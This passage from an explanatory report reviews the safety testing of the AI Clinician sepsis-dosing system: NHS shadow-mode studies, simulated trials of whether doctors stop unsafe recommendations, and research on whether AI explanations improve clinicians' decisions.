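York researchers have since adapted AMLAS to deal with this kind of problem. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues recommend that a separate team design the final tests without showing them to the developers, and that these tests cover more than the reward. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal at least 60% of the time and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It met both requirements from randomly chosen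 starting positions, with a success rate of 60.8% and an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. When the testers started it close to an obstacle, it failed both, with a success rate of 57.6% and 23.5 steps in unsafe zones.

Imrie and colleagues also argue that testers should judge sequences of actions. This applies to scenario A, where the danger comes from persistent low blood pressure. The 2022 study counted each decision separately, so it did not distinguish six brief dips in six patients from one long collapse in a single patient.

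The thresholds are expert judgements, and there is no agreed point at which blood pressure becomes dangerously low or high. The team has a fairly strong answer for blood pressure. When the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds, the AI kept its advantage in the same three scenarios. Their answer is weaker for central venous pressure, which they call a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the circulation but the best one in the data. Any new group of patients will also need new thresholds. The children's version of the AI Clinician needs its own, for example, because a mean blood pressure that is dangerous in an adult can be normal in a toddler.

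The study did not measure whether patients who received the "unsafe" doses fared worse. The authors left this out because it is difficult to estimate outcomes under a policy that nobody followed. They describe their approach as "necessary but not sufficient" and the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept. On those terms the study holds up well, because it gives developers a way to define, measure and reduce a danger, but it is much weaker as evidence that the AI is safer than a doctor.

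Recent evidence adds to the case for testing models on more than old patient records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a sepsis model whose recommendations were associated with better outcomes than doctors' decisions in a retrospective evaluation. On a set of complex written cases, however, the model tended to do worse than doctors, although the doctors' decisions were also suboptimal most of the time.

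### Two studies in NHS hospitals

The AI Clinician had been trained on old American records, so the team needed to know how it performed with current British patients. One project, Imperial College London's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, was approved in December 2021. The researchers planned to use past records from Imperial's own hospitals to check whether patients who had received the recommended doses did better, and to retrain the model on British data. The project's entry lists no research outputs.

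The first hospital study, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, according to the Health Research Authority. It used shadow mode, in which the software runs on patient data but the doctors treating those patients don't see its advice, so a dangerous recommendation couldn't harm them. Senior intensive care doctors who were off duty reviewed the advice, using batches of data with the patients' identities removed. The plan was for 15 participants in two NHS trusts, according to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The study excluded patients who were not receiving full active care or whom doctors did not expect to survive 24 hours, which should deal with much of the end-of-life problem in the Boston data.

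The second study, XP2, was meant to test whether the system could work on a busy ward, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes dedicated computers running the software in real time in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The target was 64 participants, including both doctors and patients.

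Many of the planned measurements were practical, such as how often the software failed to respond, how long it took, and how much of the necessary patient data was available around the clock. Imperial College London also planned to ask doctors three questions about each recommendation:

- Was the dose appropriate, too high or too low?
- Would they change their own prescription because of it?
- Would they step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically?

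The last question comes closest to testing safety, because a doctor who would step in to stop a dose presumably thinks it could hurt the patient, while one who only disagrees with it may still consider it harmless. The answers would still be opinions, from doctors who disagree among themselves about sepsis treatment. The study was also too small to reliably find rare dangers. If the software recommended a fatal dose to one patient in 500, a study of 64 patients would have about a 12% chance of including such a patient.

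It is unclear how far either study got. The description of XP2 refers to XP1 as having "tested the safety" of the system, but one registry copy still lists XP1 as enrolling. XP2 was due to run from 28 February to 30 June 2023. Imperial College London last updated the study's entry on the planned start date, and its status is now "unknown", the label ClinicalTrials.gov uses when a study has passed its completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years.

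As of December 2026, XP1 and XP2 appear to have no published safety results, including how often experienced doctors, looking at current NHS patients, judged the AI's advice to be dangerous. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study by members of the team, examined clinicians' acceptance of AI and their decision-making in intensive care. But acceptance is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor can accept a dangerous dose.

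## Trust: how doctors respond to AI advice

To improve care, the AI Clinician must recommend something different from what the doctor already planned. But its advice must also be close enough to normal practice to seem safe, because doctors are likely to ignore advice that looks strange. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) described this tension in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, before any hospital study of the system.

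In a small pilot, three intensive care consultants reviewed ten past patients and entered their own doses, each with a margin of uncertainty. The researchers counted another dose as acceptable to a consultant if it fell within that consultant's margin. On average, 47% of the consultants would have accepted the original AI Clinician's vasopressor dose, 64% a newer model's dose, and 70% the dose the patient had actually received. At 23% of the decision points, the original AI's vasopressor dose was outside all three consultants' margins.

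The newer model uses more of the patient's history, but its developers also kept it close to doctors' usual practice, so it was bound to score fairly well. The test can't distinguish a mistake from an improvement, because both count as disagreement with doctors.

"Trust" can mean several things here. Stated trust is what doctors say about a system, such as how useful they rate it. Reliance is how far they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, is what protects patients. It is easiest to measure when there is a right answer. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses, and AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Sepsis dosing has no such answer, so researchers have mostly measured reliance, or used advice so bad that nearly every expert would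 reject it.

### How far advice moves a dose

Faisal's group measures the influence of advice on a doctor with a formula from earlier research on how people use other people's opinions:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI advises 300, and she settles on 150. She has moved 50 of the 200 millilitres between her plan and the advice, so the influence score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

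The score doesn't measure whether the change in dose was wise. For the same change, it also shrinks as the advice gets more extreme. If the AI had advised 1,100 millilitres and the doctor had still settled on 150, the influence would be only 0.05, although the patient would receive the same extra fluid.

Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), from Faisal's laboratory, had already developed a general method for measuring how AI recommendations change people's answers. Their experiment, which did not involve clinicians, varied the quality of both the AI and its explanations. People moved further towards advice that came with an explanation, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. People may have found it reassuring just to have an explanation, without judging what it said.

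### What doctors say and what they prescribe

The group's first large experiment with doctors was the 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. The patients came from MIMIC-III, and the doctors saw each case in one of four versions:

- the patient's data alone (the baseline)
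- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation.

Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's case, so the researchers compared doses between groups of doctors rather than one doctor's dose before and after advice. The table shows how far the average dose differed from the baseline. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra information had no effect.

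| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml an hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with an explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

AI advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The researchers also conclude that doctors responded more to the AI than to their peers, but the evidence for this is weaker. They tested each kind of information only against the baseline, and the shifts in fluid dose in response to the AI and to peers differ by just 20 millilitres an hour. They also counted shifts in either direction as positive, so chance differences between groups of doctors inflate all the figures.

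Doctors' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how they responded to its advice. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 and their likelihood of using such a system at between 2 and 3, yet the advice changed the doses they prescribed. Doctors who rated the explanations highly did not follow the explained advice more closely than the others, and enthusiasm for AI beforehand did not predict who would follow the advice either. A hospital would therefore learn little about how its doctors would prescribe with an AI system by surveying them about it.

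The explanation was basic and showed doctors the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of her group, one of the AI Clinician's 750 states. That explains why the program put her in the group, but not why the recommended dose is right for her. Some participants said the measurements made no physiological sense. The result is good evidence against this kind of explanation, but not against explanations in general.

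Advice also changed how much prescriptions varied between doctors. They became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than doctors usually chose, and more varied when it was higher. An AI system would therefore not necessarily make treatment more consistent.

### Would a doctor stop a dangerous dose?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated simulated patients in a mock ward. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, which gave 228 trials. The doctors prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation, and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

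The researchers invented the AI's advice. It was safe in 152 trials and unsafe in 76, when it recommended an extreme overdose or underdose. In one case it recommended giving much more vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors believed the system was real and had done well on past records, but they knew nobody had tested it on current patients.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe dose recommendations, letting about 13 through. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones, or about 44.

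The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 92% of unsafe recommendations against 29% of safe ones, but these two percentages are not comparable. The 92% includes cases where doctors did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, and the 29% leaves such cases out. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any advice, in 36% after safe advice and in 57% after unsafe advice. The researchers reasonably assume that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, but the senior doctors in the study stopped only 83% of the unsafe recommendations themselves.

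Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses than senior doctors, though the difference was not statistically significant. The junior doctors made up for this by asking for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), so the safety of their decisions depended on someone being available to ask. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when senior advice is available.

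A doctor can refuse an automatic dose and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram a minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses showed the reverse pattern, changing by 40 millilitres an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues describe unsafe advice as less influential, which fits the fluid figures but not the vasopressor figures. However, the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

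In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. The decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In each of the other two, a junior doctor who had intended to stop an unsafe dose was persuaded to accept it. With so few cases, the true rate of such reversals could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The finding matters mainly because intensive care staff work in teams, and a colleague's confidence in a system can influence a doctor who has correctly doubted it.

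### Where the doctors looked

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) measured attention by counting fixations, the times a doctor's gaze settled on something. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The doctors evidently noticed that something was wrong, but they did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often to find out what.

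The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five measurements that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the program.

If doctors use explanations to check suspicious advice, they should look at them more when the advice is unsafe. Explanations received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a real one, so it remains unclear whether doctors turned to the explanations for help.

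For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who read them carefully would have found no sign that the dose was dangerous. A larger sample would not have solved this problem. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge it and outline a six-part experiment that would vary both the quality of the explanation and the safety of the advice. The simulation alone can't show whether a good explanation would help doctors reject a dangerous dose.

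These doctors' ratings again predicted their behaviour poorly. They gave the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, a much better score than in the 2023 study, but the explanations they rated highest were not the ones they looked at most.

### Accepting part of the advice

An American team tested the AI Clinician independently and reached similar conclusions about explanations. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the system on newer records from the same Boston source and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients while thinking aloud. They chose cases in which the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

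Explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and increased its effect on their confidence, but hardly changed their decisions. Clinicians agreed with the AI on both drugs about 42% of the time, with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. The sample was small, and everyone saw the plain advice before the explained advice, so practice may have affected the ratings.

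The recordings showed why agreement is a crude measure. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout. Two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they were. Twelve, the largest group, negotiated by accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, changing the amount, or giving one treatment now and keeping the other for later. One clinician who had planned to give fluid was willing to follow the AI instead because the choice was "a coin toss anyway".

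Negotiation seems a sensible way to use uncertain advice, but it makes the evidence for the AI harder to apply. The estimates of the AI's benefit assume that doctors follow its policy. A doctor who combines the AI's vasopressor dose with her own fluid dose is giving a treatment that neither the AI recommended nor the original doctors chose, and nobody has estimated how well it works. A trial would therefore have to test doctors working with the software, because the benefit estimated for the AI's policy alone may not apply.

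Clinicians also had good reasons to disagree. Eleven of the 24 wanted information that the AI never receives, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid would help. Others objected to the doses. One compared the AI's suggestion of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which call for fluid first, although such a system might improve care by departing from standard practice.

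In the British pilot, Micocci and colleagues interviewed a handful of doctors and nurses from three London hospitals, partly about a single patient with sepsis. These participants also preferred suggestions that matched their own view, and they wanted a clear rationale for the rest. A junior doctor said that on a night shift they would follow the AI only if it agreed with their own judgement and seemed sensible, and would rather ask a colleague. One nurse couldn't see why the AI kept the patient on a low dose of vasopressor after blood pressure had reached its target.

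The pilot included few people and only one case, so it can't show how common these views are. But it adds the perspective of nurses, who adjust the doses from hour to hour within limits that doctors set. If nurses don't understand a recommendation, it may not be carried out even if a doctor agrees with it.

### Do reasons help?

The fellowship set out to give doctors reasons they could understand, but the experiments give little evidence that this alone improves decisions. Doctors understood the explanations well enough to rate them, and doctors in the American study liked them, but no study showed that the explanations improved prescribing.

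More recent research on antibiotics had similar results. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, and could recognise and ignore incorrect advice. The researchers expect explanations to play a minor role at the bedside, and think clinical evidence will do more to earn doctors' trust.

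The best evidence that explanations do help doctors comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. Radiologists who copied its diagnoses would have gained 5 points, so the explanations may account for only part of the 7.2-point difference.

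Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions no more accurately when the AI explained its predictions. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a plain prediction and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The explanations did help doctors judge when to be confident. Members of the public fared worse, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer made them more likely to accept it.

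These studies disagree partly because some of their explanations are easier for doctors to check than others. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan. A doctor who is told that a patient's age and urea level put her in a certain group can't do the same, because the link between the group and the dose comes from thousands of old records. In the American sepsis study, clinicians got more use from a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had chosen each one. It let them compare their own plan with the AI's, although some worried that it would steer beginners towards common mistakes.

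Even a good explanation may not settle a disagreement. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), several clinicians wanted explanations that fitted how they already thought. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink. But if the AI has found a pattern that doctors don't know about, they may find an accurate explanation implausible and be misled by a familiar one.

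### The doctor as a safeguard

The AI Clinician's safety depends heavily on doctors rejecting its worst advice, and a rejection rate of 83% is too low for that to be the only protection. The rate may also be lower in practice. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and when the researchers tried out the cases on colleagues beforehand, 93% of the ratings agreed on which advice was safe. Doctors would probably miss more of the borderline errors. Those in the study also had no emergencies to distract them.

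Unsafe advice was also far more common in the simulation than it should be in practice. It appeared in one trial in three, whereas the retrained AI Clinician gave advice its developers define as dangerous at about 2% of decision points. If doctors stopped advice at the same rates as in the simulation, out of 1,000 recommendations they would block about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and 284 of the 980 others. Some of those 284 would be the unfamiliar advice that was meant to improve care. But doctors who rarely see an error may become less watchful and let more advice through, dangerous or not.

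Doctors are probably better at noticing when an AI recommends a mistake they rarely make than one they often make. In the Boston records, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, but they seldom gave the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure.

The rate can vary widely between medical tasks. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Intensive care doctors are much better able to recognise wrong advice about doses of drugs they use every day.

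Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm when doctors saw it before forming their own opinion. In the simulation, every doctor had to choose a dose before seeing the AI's. A hospital system that displays its advice continuously would lose that protection unless doctors had to enter their own plan first, which takes time on a busy ward.

Experience with a system may not correct the problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experiments were simpler than real practice because participants only chose whether to give a treatment, and they may have assumed that the AI was already validated. Learning would be harder in sepsis, because a patient may die after good advice or recover after bad advice, and one doctor sees too few similar cases to tell good advice from bad.
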